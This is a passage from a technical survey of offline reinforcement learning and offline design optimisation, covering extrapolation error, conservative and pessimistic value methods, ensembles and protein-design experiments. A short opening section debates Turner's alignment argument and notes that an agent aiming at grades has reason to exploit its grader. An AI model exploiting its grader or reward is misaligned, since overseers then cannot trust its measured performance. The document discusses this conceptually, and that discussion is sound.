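In a later essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. He argues that training could produce an agent that aims at diamonds even if its training rewards would be unsafe to maximise. He objects to agents that aim at the grader's output, but accepts that graders may be useful in training.

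Critics replied that this moves the difficulty into training. If a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for diamonds and rewards them, the agent may come to value pictures. It would then pursue the wrong goal competently, with no wish to deceive itself. Turner's example of the sweets shows that a value can survive losing some of its parts, but it does not cover a value that was wrong from the start. Defenders of his view answer that an agent aiming at grades has the same problem, since its grader may be wrong, and that it also has a reason to exploit the grader.

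There is also disagreement about how much searching a useful agent can avoid. People consider few plans, yet they still fall for scams and join destructive cults. An AI that did as much intellectual work as a whole society might have to consider as many ideas, and would then meet more misleading ones than one person does. Turner replied that other people design many of the ideas that mislead us, whereas an agent planning for itself would be trying to avoid them. He did raise his estimate of how common such ideas are.

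## Value functions learned from fixed data, 2018 to 2026

An agent that acts on its value estimates can correct some of their errors. If its value function rates an action at 5 but the action is worth 0, the agent tries it, receives 0 and lowers the estimate. KataGo's self-play corrects many overrated moves this way. It doesn't correct underrated actions, because the agent has no reason to try them.

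Agents that gather data as they learn often use optimism. They add a bonus to each action's estimated value, larger for actions they have tried less often, and take the action with the highest total. This can lead the agent to discover a good action it had rarely tried. If the action is bad, the agent loses some reward, but the new data lower both the estimate and the bonus.

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of records, such as patients' treatment histories or recordings of people driving. It suits tasks where trying doubtful actions would be dangerous or expensive. Because the agent cannot act until training ends, an overrated action can keep its high value throughout training, and the agent can select it again each time it searches for the highest value.

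### How one wrong value spreads

Suppose a task has three states and a discount factor of 0.9. In the records, moving forward leads from state 1 to state 2 and then to state 3, with no reward. Moving forward from state 3 ends the task with a reward of 1. The records also include an exit from state 1 that ends the task with a reward of 2. Nobody has tried jumping in state 3. Jumping there would end the task with a reward of 0, but the network happens to value it at 5. All the other values start out correct.

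| Action | Correct value | After one round of updates | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in state 3 (never tried) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Forward in state 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward in state 2 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Forward in state 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 4.05 |
| Exit from state 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first round sets the value of moving forward in state 2 to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the second carries the error back to state 1. The agent then ignores the exit, moves forward twice, jumps and receives nothing. Two of the three wrong values are for actions whose outcomes are in the data. The training loss is zero despite these errors, because every recorded action's value equals its target.

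An agent that could act would jump once, receive 0 and correct that value. Two more rounds of updates would then restore 0.9 and 0.81.

In a neural network, the error can also grow, because changing one value changes others. Suppose the network always values the jump at 1.2 times the value of moving forward in state 2. Each update then multiplies the value of moving forward by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. After 100 updates, that value is more than 2,000 times its original size, although no reward in the task exceeds 2.

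### Two agents with the same data

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this problem extrapolation error. They demonstrated it using DDPG, the actor-critic method on which TD3 builds, to control a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. In each experiment, one agent controlled the robot to produce data, and a second agent learned only from those data.

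| Data for the offline agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Everything the first agent experienced in a million training steps, with large random changes to its actions | Much worse than the first agent, with very unstable values |
| The first agent's experience as it arrived, with both agents learning from it at the same time | Much worse than the first agent in every trial, with diverging values |
| A million steps by a fully trained agent | Soon abandoned the expert's actions and failed to learn, with diverging values |

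The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same records, so a shortage of data or a generally poor algorithm would have affected both. But only the first agent tried the actions that it overrated, so only its errors led to data that could correct them, and its value estimates stayed stable. The first experiment suggests that varied data may not be enough to correct such errors.

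### Allowing only familiar actions

As a remedy, Fujimoto and colleagues proposed choosing only actions like those in the data. In a task with few states and actions, each target takes its maximum only over actions recorded in the next state. In the three-state example, this rules out the jump, so the value of moving forward in state 2 stays at 0.9 and the agent takes the exit. They proved that if outcomes involve no chance and the records form complete paths, this rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the data.

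For continuous actions, their algorithm, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), approximates the rule:

1. A network trained to imitate the recorded actions proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly towards a higher value, by no more than a fixed amount.
3. A critic rates the results, and the agent takes the one with the highest rating.

BCQ is imitation when it has one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and adjustments are unlimited. Without adjustments, it is best-of-n in each state, so it is at most n times as likely to choose any given action as the imitating network is.

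BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task, and its value estimates were stable. Plain imitation did better than BCQ when the data came from an expert. When the expert acted at random 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions, BCQ learned to perform much better than the expert had. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had produced all the data, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy.

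When outcomes involve chance, BCQ's rule for small tasks accepts an action that succeeded once by luck as readily as one that succeeded a thousand times.

### Lowering values away from the data

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put no limit on the agent's actions and changed how the value function trains. Their method, CQL, minimises this loss:

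loss = α · [average Q(s, a) over the policy's actions − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − target)²

All three averages use states from the data. Minimising the first term lowers values at actions the policy prefers. The second term has a minus sign, so minimising the loss raises values at recorded actions. The squared term keeps values near their usual targets, and α sets the strength of the first two terms.

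The effect is easy to calculate for one state with a separate value for each action. Let b(a) be the share of the state's records that contain action a, p(a) the policy's probability of taking it, and T(a) its target. The part of the loss that depends on Q(a) is

α · [p(a) − b(a)] · Q(a) + ½ · b(a) · (Q(a) − T(a))²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = T(a) − α · [p(a)/b(a) − 1]

CQL lowers each value by α(ρ − 1), where ρ is the density ratio. Averaged over the policy's actions, the reduction is α(C − 1), where C is the state's coverage coefficient.

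Suppose 90% of the records contain action A, with a target of 5, and 10% contain action B, with a target of 6. A policy that takes B 90% of the time has a density ratio of 9 on B and 0.11 on A. With α = 0.5, B's value falls to 2 and A's rises to 5.44, so the policy shifts towards A. This shift lowers the density ratio on B and shrinks the penalty. A's value of 5.44 is above its target of 5, so CQL does not make every value an underestimate. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the average value over the policy's actions is an underestimate. Their proofs cover tables, linear functions and some networks, but not deep networks in general.

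CQL usually replaces the first average with log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over all actions. This puts most of the downward pressure on the highest values. If three actions have values of 5, 6 and 10, the action rated at 10 gets 98% of that pressure.

The table gives scores on D4RL, a set of offline tasks, scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. Soft actor-critic is a standard method with no correction for missing data. The earlier offline methods are BEAR and two versions of BRAC, which keep the policy close to the one that produced the data.

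| Task and data | Soft actor-critic | Imitation | Best earlier offline method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, expert data | 0.7 | 109.0 | 110.3 | 109.9 |
| Walker2d, data from a moderately good policy | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert data | 53.0 | 1.3 | 30.2 | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert data | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
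| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, human data | 6.3 | 34.4 | 8.1 | 37.5 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, data partly from an imitator | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL's largest gains came on mixed data and in the mazes, where success requires combining parts of different recorded paths. On data from a single policy, it performed about as well as the best earlier method, and imitation clearly outperformed it on one of the pen tasks. CQL's lead over imitation may depend on the version of the data. In later results on revised D4RL data, imitation scored 70.9 on the Walker2d task with moderately good data, up from 6.6, while CQL scored 79.5.

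The penalty can also discourage good actions that are rare in the data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL performed worse on mixed data as the share of random data rose, which the penalty's formula may explain. If a share f of the records contain the expert's action, a policy that always takes that action has C = 1/f. The penalty is then α when f is 1/2, 9α when f is 1/10 and 99α when f is 1/100, even if there are enough records to estimate the action's value accurately.

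### Subtracting the uncertainty

For a given α, CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the data, so it is the same whether 1% of the records means one record or 10,000. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed a penalty that reflects how accurate each estimate is. Call it Γ(s, a). It has to be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate is wrong by more than its own penalty. In a task with a fixed number of steps, their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards:

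1. Estimate the reward plus the value of the next state for every state and action.
2. Subtract Γ(s, a), and replace any negative result with 0.
3. Take the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value for the step before.

This algorithm subtracts the same kind of term that optimistic agents add. In the three-state example, the jump's penalty must be at least 5 to cover its error, so the jump's value becomes 0 and the error never reaches state 2.

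For a single choice, the regret is at most twice the penalty on the best action, however poor the data on the other actions are. The reason is the same as in worst-case choice over an uncertainty set. Without the penalties, an agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and its regret can be as large as the error on that action plus the error on the best one. Any action might have the highest estimate, so limiting the regret would require good data on all of them.

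Over several steps, Jin and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ 2 × the sum over steps of the average penalty along the best policy's path

Records of good driving can be enough to learn to drive well, even if they contain no crashes. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can remove the uncertainty about the best policy's own actions.

### An action with 1,000 observations and one with two

Suppose action A has 1,000 recorded rewards and action B has two, and rewards vary around each action's true value with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the average reward is 0.03 for A and 0.71 for B. A pessimistic agent subtracts two standard errors from each average, which lowers A's by 0.06 and B's by 1.41.

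| | A worth 0.5, B worth 0 | A worth 0, B worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing B by its average | 24% | 76% |
| Average regret when choosing by the averages | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Chance of choosing B with the penalty | 0.4% | 11% |
| Average regret with the penalty | 0.002 | 0.44 |
| Twice the penalty on the better action | 0.13 | 2.8 |

When an agent chooses B by its average but B is worth 0, that average is typically about 0.9. The penalty almost eliminates this mistake, but the agent then usually misses B when B is better. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes this drawback of avoiding regions with little data. If the two cases are equally likely, pessimism has an average regret of 0.22, compared with 0.12 for choosing by the average.

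Pessimism has a clearer advantage when there are many rarely tried actions. With 100 actions like B, all worth 0, an agent that picks the action with the highest average almost always chooses one of them instead of A. A penalty of two standard errors reduces the chance of this to 36%, and a penalty of 3.5 standard errors reduces it to about 0.3%. Pessimism also works well when the data comes from someone who usually took good actions, because the best action then has plenty of records.

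In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) express the guarantee using C*, the largest ratio of how often the best policy reaches a state and action to how often that pair appears in the data. The coverage coefficient, by contrast, is an average. For a single choice with N records, they show that pessimism's regret is roughly √(C*/N), leaving out constants and logarithms. In the example, C* is 1.002 if A is better and 501 if B is, so √(C*/N) is 0.03 or 0.71, respectively.

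Rashidinejad and colleagues also found a case in which a simpler rule does better than pessimism. If the data come from someone who took the best action more than half the time, choosing the most common action is usually right, even though it ignores the rewards. If the person took the best action 60% of the time, the rule's chance of error after 1,000 records is below one in 700 million. The researchers prove that pessimism cannot match the best possible rate both in this case and when the best action is rarer, unless the agent knows which case applies. When the agent has to choose in several different situations, pessimism does match the best rate, however often the data contain the best action. With nearly expert data, its regret is then inversely proportional to the number of records, so a hundred times as many records cut it a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

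A penalty based only on counts can be far too large. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, compares two penalties. The first is proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps and n is the number of records of an action. The second replaces H with the standard deviation of the sum of the reward and the next state's value. With 100 steps, 100 records and a standard deviation of 2, the penalty falls from 10 to 0.2, ignoring constants and smaller terms. The reduction matters most for good actions with few records, which pessimistic methods tend to reject.

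### Measuring uncertainty with several networks

A robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. A common substitute for counting is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Where there are many similar records, training makes the networks' ratings agree. Elsewhere the ratings depend partly on the starting weights, so they tend to differ more.

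The agent can subtract a multiple of this spread from the mean rating, or it can use the lowest rating, as TD3 does with two critics. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean, so the two rules have similar effects.

Neither rule detects an error that all the networks share. Suppose each network's rating is too high by 5 plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of ten ratings is still 3.46 too high on average, and even the lowest of a million is 0.1 too high. Networks of the same design may extend a trend in the same way. If the records show a robot earning more reward as it runs faster, all the networks may predict even higher rewards at speeds where the robot would fall over. A shared training target can also give the networks a common error, as with TD3's critics.

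Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with the returns that policies actually achieved in Hopper. The table gives the prediction minus the actual return.

| Data | CQL | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 4 | Lowest of 10 | Lowest of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and expert | −43 | 3.7 million | 2.9 million | 320,000 | 24,000 |
| Mixed | −11 | 15 million | 60,000 | 8,900 | 2,500 |
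| Moderate | −7 | 26 trillion | 440 million | 1.1 trillion | 885,000 |

Only CQL underestimated the returns. Without the term that raises values at recorded actions, its predictions were too low by 23 to 157. Larger ensembles usually reduced the error, but even ensembles of 20 networks enormously overestimated the returns. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how closely the networks' errors agreed, so shared errors are only a likely explanation for the ensemble results.

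Ensembles can work much better if training keeps their members different. EDAC, a 2021 method, adds a term to the loss to do this. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) collects scores in which EDAC beat CQL on 11 of 12 D4RL tasks. On Hopper with moderate data, EDAC scored 101.6 and CQL scored 61.9.

### States at the end of a simulation

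Model-based methods try to supply the missing trials by simulating them. The records are used to train a model that predicts the next state and reward, and the agent is then trained in that model. Because prediction errors build up, each simulation starts from a recorded state and lasts only a few steps. Most methods also penalize the agent where the model is uncertain, on the assumption that the model's errors are the main danger.

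Sims and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator, which has no errors and so makes every such penalty zero. If model error were the whole problem, performance should have improved. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method of this kind, with RAVL, the alternative they proposed.

| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact simulator |
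|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, moderate | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, moderate | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, moderate and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, moderate | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine data sets tested, though its score hardly changed on two of the HalfCheetah sets. Sims and colleagues traced the failures to states that the agent can reach only on the last step of a simulation. Suppose every recorded state lies between −2 and 2 on a line, each step moves at most one unit, and simulations last ten steps. The agent can get beyond 11 only on the tenth step, when the simulation stops. The value of a state beyond 11 enters the targets for earlier states, but the agent never acts from that state, so no update corrects its value. Every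 action in such a state is untried, whereas the jump in the three-state example was a single untried action.

They reproduced the failure in a similar two-dimensional task with exact dynamics. Performance improved for the first 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to head for untested states, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching the edge states and performance collapsed. Supplying correct values for the edge states prevented the collapse, although this affected only 0.4% of the states used in training. This is strong evidence that wrong values at the edge states caused the collapse in that task. On D4RL, model errors could have explained the inflated values only if the simulated rewards had been around 100 million, but they never exceeded 10.

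RAVL drops the penalty for model uncertainty and uses the lowest rating from an ensemble of value functions, with EDAC's term to keep the value functions different from one another. In the plane task, their ratings differed much more at the edge than elsewhere. Penalties for model uncertainty had probably worked partly by accident, since a learned model also tends to be uncertain far from the data, where edge states are common. Sims and colleagues note that models for the D4RL tasks are already very accurate. Model errors could matter more in a task that is harder to predict, and an agent might then need both the penalty for model uncertainty and the lowest rating from the ensemble.

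### From values to actions

Even a good value function still has to be turned into a policy. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared ways of doing so in 15,488 training runs on eight tasks. They used methods that finish training the value function before training the policy, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. Their three ways of obtaining a policy were:

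- **Weighted imitation** copies recorded actions, giving each a weight of e raised to α times the amount by which its value exceeds the state's value.
- **Sampling** draws several actions from an imitating network and takes the one with the highest value, as BCQ does without its adjustments.
- **Constrained gradient** moves the policy's action towards higher values, with an added term that keeps it close to the recorded actions.

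The table gives scores when both stages use the full data. SARSA learns the value of continuing to follow the policy that collected the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) estimates the value of the best recorded actions. Scores are comparable only within a task.

| Task and value function | Weighted imitation | Sampling | Constrained gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker with exploratory data, SARSA | 146 | 256 | 351 |
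| Walker with exploratory data, IQL | 191 | 368 | 425 |
| Large maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large maze, IQL | 38 | 45 | 43 |
| Hopper, SARSA | 60 | 52 | 64 |
| Hopper, IQL | 55 | 44 | 52 |

On the walker task, replacing weighted imitation with the constrained gradient more than doubled the score for both value functions, while replacing SARSA with IQL added 45 to 112 points. In the large maze, the choice of value function determined the result, because no method of choosing actions worked with SARSA's values.

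Training the value function on more data also helped on the walker task. When that data grew from 100,000 steps to ten million and the policy's data stayed at ten million, IQL's score rose from 97 to 425 with the constrained gradient but only from 96 to 191 with weighted imitation. Weighted imitation only reweights recorded actions, so it can miss much of the benefit of a better value function.

Park and colleagues also found that policies often acted nearly optimally in states like those in the data but failed in new states encountered during deployment. They suggest collecting data from a wider range of states, even if the recorded actions are worse, or using the value function to keep adjusting the policy during deployment. The second approach depends on the value function being accurate in states missing from its training data.

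These results are consistent with the earlier ones on extrapolation error. SARSA and IQL take their targets from recorded actions, so they avoid the feedback that made values diverge in Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's experiments. The constrained gradient searches for actions that the value function rates highly, but it performed well because its second term kept the search from going far beyond the data.

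## Designing objects with a learned model, 2019 to 2026

A laboratory that wants a better protein often has a table of earlier designs and their measured results. Making and measuring a new design is slow, so the laboratory may train a network on the table and search for the design that the network scores highest. If the laboratory takes no new measurements during the search, researchers call the task offline model-based optimisation. It resembles offline reinforcement learning with a single decision, in which the action is a whole design.

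*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collected eight tasks of this kind as a common test. They include designing DNA sequences that bind to a protein, superconducting materials, and the body shapes of two simulated four-legged robots, Ant and D'Kitty. A method receives a table of designs and their values, then proposes 128 new designs. Only the best of the 128 counts, which makes the measure lenient because the rest can be worthless. The score is that design's value on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in a full collection of known designs.

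A search can find a design better than any in the table if the value has a simple structure. Suppose a robot's speed is the sum of one amount that depends on its legs and another that depends on its body. One robot in the table has legs worth 5 and a body worth 1, and another has legs worth 2 and a body worth 5. A model that learns the two amounts separately can combine the better legs with the better body for a speed of 10, while the fastest robot in the table reaches 7. Additivity is a stronger assumption than the limit on each mutation's effect in the earlier protein example, so it can allow an untested design to win, which that limit never did.

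### Why gradient ascent leaves the valid designs

Good designs usually fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues drew 3,200 random designs for several tasks, and most of the designs had low values. A network trained only on valid designs learns little about directions that lead away from them.

Suppose every robot in a table has left and right legs of equal length, and its speed equals that length. A linear score a · left + b · right fits the table exactly whenever a + b = 1. Each training example moves a and b by the same amount because its legs are equal, so the difference between a and b stays at its random starting value.

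Starting from legs of length 1, one gradient ascent step of size 1 with a = 3 and b = −2 gives a left leg of 4 and a right leg of −1. This impossible robot gets a score of 14. With a = b = 0.5, the same step gives two legs of 1.5 and a correct score of 1.5. Both models have zero error on any test set of symmetrical robots.

Designs near the valid ones can also be bad. In the D'Kitty task, slightly turning the base of one front leg can greatly reduce the robot's performance.

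### Conservative objective models

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, use gradient ascent during training to find designs that the network may overrate. Their method, COMs, has four steps:

1. Take designs from the table and score them with the current network.
2. From each one, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the score.
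3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss below, then return to the first step with other designs.
4. When training ends, start from the best design in the table, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the finished score, and propose the design at the end.

The loss is

α · [average s(x) over the designs that ascent reached − average s(x) over the table] + ½ · average over the table of (s(x) − measured value)²

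The training loss for conservative objective models (COMs) has two terms. The first lowers the model's scores for designs the search tends to reach and raises them for the measured designs, like the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL). The second is a squared error that fits the model to the measurements. COMs resembles adversarial training, but it does not assume that an altered design keeps its original value. The final search takes as many steps as the searches in training, so that it stays in the region where training lowered the scores.

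The right α is hard to find without measuring new designs, so Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues set a limit on the difference in square brackets and had the algorithm adjust α to meet it. With values on a common scale, they used a limit of 0.5 for every continuous task and 2 for every discrete one.

A score with one input, s(x) = w · x + constant, shows the effect. Suppose inputs and measured values both have a standard deviation of 1, and ordinary training gives w = 0.8. Fifty steps of size 0.05 move a design by 2.5w and raise its score by 2.5w². Plain ascent therefore moves it by 2 and predicts a gain of 1.6. If the designs that ascent reached stay fixed while the weights change, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

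α · 2.5w + (w − 0.8) = 0, so w = 0.8/(1 + 2.5α)

Limiting the predicted gain to 0.5 requires w = 0.45, which means α = 0.32. The final search then moves the design by only 1.1. In this linear case COMs shrinks the slope everywhere, but a network can lower its scores outside the data while changing them less within the data.

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the score on average does not exceed the true value at the designs that ascent reaches. The proof uses an approximation for neural networks and assumes a limit on how fast the true value changes. It covers only designs that ascent reaches from the data within the set number of steps.

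The table gives their results. The cautious ensemble uses gradient ascent to maximize the lowest score from five networks. The judge is the source of the values for new designs.

| Task | Judge | Best design in the table | Plain gradient ascent | Cautious ensemble | COMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | learned | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA, 8 letters | exact | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 | 0.945 |
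| DNA, 50 letters | learned | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.696 | 0.699 |
| Superconductor | learned | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.439 |
| Ant | simulator | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | simulator | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 | 0.949 |
| Hopper controller | simulator | 1.0 | 1.035 | 1.391 | 2.056 |

Plain ascent produced Ant robots much worse than the best one it started with. COMs prevented this, but did worse than plain ascent on the superconductors and the short DNA sequences. Plain ascent could also do well on some tasks if someone chose the number of steps by hand, but its designs soon got worse with more steps. Choosing that number requires the designs' true values, which an offline method does not have. COMs was much less sensitive to the number of steps.

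COMs averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next best method. Almost all of that lead came, in roughly equal parts, from Ant and the Hopper controller, for which a design is a list of 5,126 network weights. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) leaves out the Hopper task because the benchmark rescales its designs incorrectly, and notes that other recent work also omits it. Without Hopper, COMs averages 0.81 and the best competing method, a different one from before, averages 0.80, so the original average is weak evidence that COMs is better overall.

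### Generating, reweighting and staying close

Model inversion networks learn to generate a design from a value, rather than predict a value from a design. The user then requests a design with a high value. The method assumes that the generator has learned what valid designs look like, and that the relation between designs and values continues above the highest measured value.

Conditioning by adaptive sampling, or CbAS, starts with a generative model of the table, b(x), and shifts it in stages towards designs likely to exceed a threshold. If P(x) is the predicted probability that design x exceeds the threshold, and A is the average of P(x) over b, the target is

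p(x) = b(x) · P(x)/A

Since P(x) is at most 1, no design becomes more than 1/A times as likely as it is under b. If A is 1%, the limit is 100, the same as for a quantiliser with q = 0.01. This limit keeps the search close to the data if b describes the data well. Raising the threshold lowers A and loosens the limit.

Autofocusing retrains the score as CbAS moves, weighting each example in the table by p(x)/b(x). The score then fits best where CbAS is searching, but only if the table has designs there. With these weights, N examples provide roughly as much information as N/C equally weighted ones, where C is the coverage coefficient. If C is 1,000, a table of 17,000 superconductors is equivalent to about 17. In the *Design-Bench* results, CbAS did better without autofocusing on six of eight tasks.

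Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues report scores of 0.913 for model inversion and 0.876 for CbAS on the Ant task, both far above plain gradient ascent. *Design-Bench* gives model inversion only 0.445 on the same task. That score and two others in the same row are identical to the scores for gradient ascent on an ensemble's average, so all three are probably copying errors.

The simplest way to stay close to a known design is to cap the number of changes made to it. Researchers who do this assume that better designs exist within the cap and that the model's scores are still accurate there, which they can check by making and testing some of those designs.

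### Proteins that researchers made and measured

GB1 is a small part of a bacterial protein that binds to the antibody IgG. *Neural networks to learn protein sequence–function relationships from deep mutational scanning data* reports an early trial of five versions of GB1 designed by a neural network, at increasing distances from the natural sequence. Only the version closest to the natural sequence was soluble.

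In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues (2023) trained 100 convolutional networks on measurements of nearly every version of the protein GB1 with one or two changed amino acids. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. Their predictions agreed closely within two changes of natural GB1, then diverged further with each additional change. Some predictions became so extreme that the researchers considered them unlikely to be valid.

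They then searched for high scores with eight models: a linear model, a simple fully connected network, three convolutional networks, a graph network that uses the protein's structure, and two ensembles of the 100 networks. One ensemble scored each design by the median of its networks' predictions, and the other used the 5th percentile, a form of pessimism. For each model, they took 41 designs at each of six distances, from 5 to 50 changes, and tested them on the surface of yeast cells.

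The searches selected designs for high predicted binding at every distance, but measured binding was high only near the data. At 5 and 10 changes, nearly all the designs from the linear model and the simple network bound better than natural GB1, but success fell sharply beyond that. The researchers retested ten designs that had bound in the first screen. All five with 5 to 10 changes bound better than natural GB1, and all five with 20 changes bound less well. They also retested ten designs with 40 or 50 changes that had reached the cell surface without binding. Nine appeared there at least as strongly as natural GB1, which suggests that they folded properly even though they did not bind.

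Accuracy on existing data was a poor guide to which model would design best. On a separate set of 121,174 versions with four changes, the graph network found more of the true top 100 than any other model, and the linear model's predictions were clearly the least accurate. In the design test at 10 changes, however, the linear model did far better than the graph network and the single convolutional networks, few of whose designs bound strongly. The linear model used only changes that were beneficial on their own. Both ensembles consisted of convolutional networks but matched the simple models, so combining many networks removed much of the damage caused by random starting weights.

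Several improved designs gave a stronger signal but did not bind IgG significantly more strongly at equilibrium. Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the experiment that supplied the training data partly measured how slowly the proteins released IgG, so the models may have slowed release instead of strengthening equilibrium binding.

### When the judge is also a learned model

Few research groups can make thousands of proteins, so many benchmarks use a second learned model to score designs. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues defend this as a compromise that makes testing practical. They train the scoring models on more data than the competing methods receive, which should make the scores more accurate on new designs. Two of their eight tasks, superconductors and drug molecules, use a random forest, which scores a design by averaging the measured values of training designs that fall into the same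 branches of many decision trees. The forest can therefore never score a design above the best one in its training data, and it gives an impossible design an ordinary value.

A judge's reported accuracy is an average over known designs. *Anchored Scenario Coverage for Failure-Aware First-Hit Batch Inverse Design* (2026) uses a similar judge for superconductors, which explains 91% of the variation in critical temperature among held-out materials, with a mean error of about 6 kelvin. The paper treats the judge's predictions as the truth for newly generated materials too, though the judge may be less accurate on them.

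*Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the judge affects the ranking of 12 design methods. On the fluorescent protein task, three different methods ranked first when the same judge was retrained with five random seeds. Changing the judge's architecture had a larger effect. A Bayesian optimisation method ranked last under two judges and second under a third.

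Agreement between judges can also mislead. On the 50-letter DNA task, the method BootGen came first with all five seeds, but fewer than 30% of its sequences passed basic checks of biological plausibility, such as having no unusually long run of one letter. The judge rated the all-A sequence 0.78 and the all-T sequence 0.86, although the highest measured value was 0.73. A search that finds such sequences gets a high benchmark score because of the judge's errors. If the judge and the model that guided the search learned from overlapping data, they may well overrate the same designs.

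Surana and colleagues trained a model on 1% of the 65,536 sequences in the 8-letter DNA task. Because every sequence has a laboratory value, they could measure the model's errors on all of them. The errors were largest for the very worst sequences and the very best, which are the ones a designer is trying to find.

*Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (2024) recommends also testing design methods on artificial tasks whose values come from an exact formula. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024) describes one family of these tasks, Ehrlich functions, designed to make it easy to tell when a method has found the best answer. Exact values prevent a method from exploiting a learned model's errors, but success on an artificial task may not carry over to real proteins.

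*RECOB* (2026), a benchmark based on chemistry and materials experiments, excludes tasks whose learned judge predicts held-out measurements poorly or inconsistently. Most of its checks use random splits of the data, so passing them does not show that a judge stays accurate on the designs a search will reach. *Generative Refinement for Low-Budget Black-Box Optimization* (2026) identifies other biases in Design-Bench. Some of the benchmark's data came from an earlier evolutionary search, which covered some regions densely and others hardly at all, and the superconductor judge is biased towards smoothness. This criticism favours the paper's own method, which did comparatively badly on these tasks.

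### Results in 2026

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compared 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks. Their own method, UGTL, uses the table to build chains of neighbouring designs with rising values. It uses the gradient of an ensemble of networks to choose each next design, and gives the gradient less weight where the networks disagree. A generative model learns from these chains and extends them towards a value 1.3 to 1.5 times the best in the table. LTR, the runner-up, trains its score to rank designs.

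| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| COMs | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| LTR | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

UGTL beats LTR on three tasks, but its lead exceeds the standard deviation between runs only on Ant. COMs beats plain ascent only on the two robot tasks. On the other three tasks, five years of new methods have improved on plain ascent by at most 0.03, so the need for caution depends heavily on the task.

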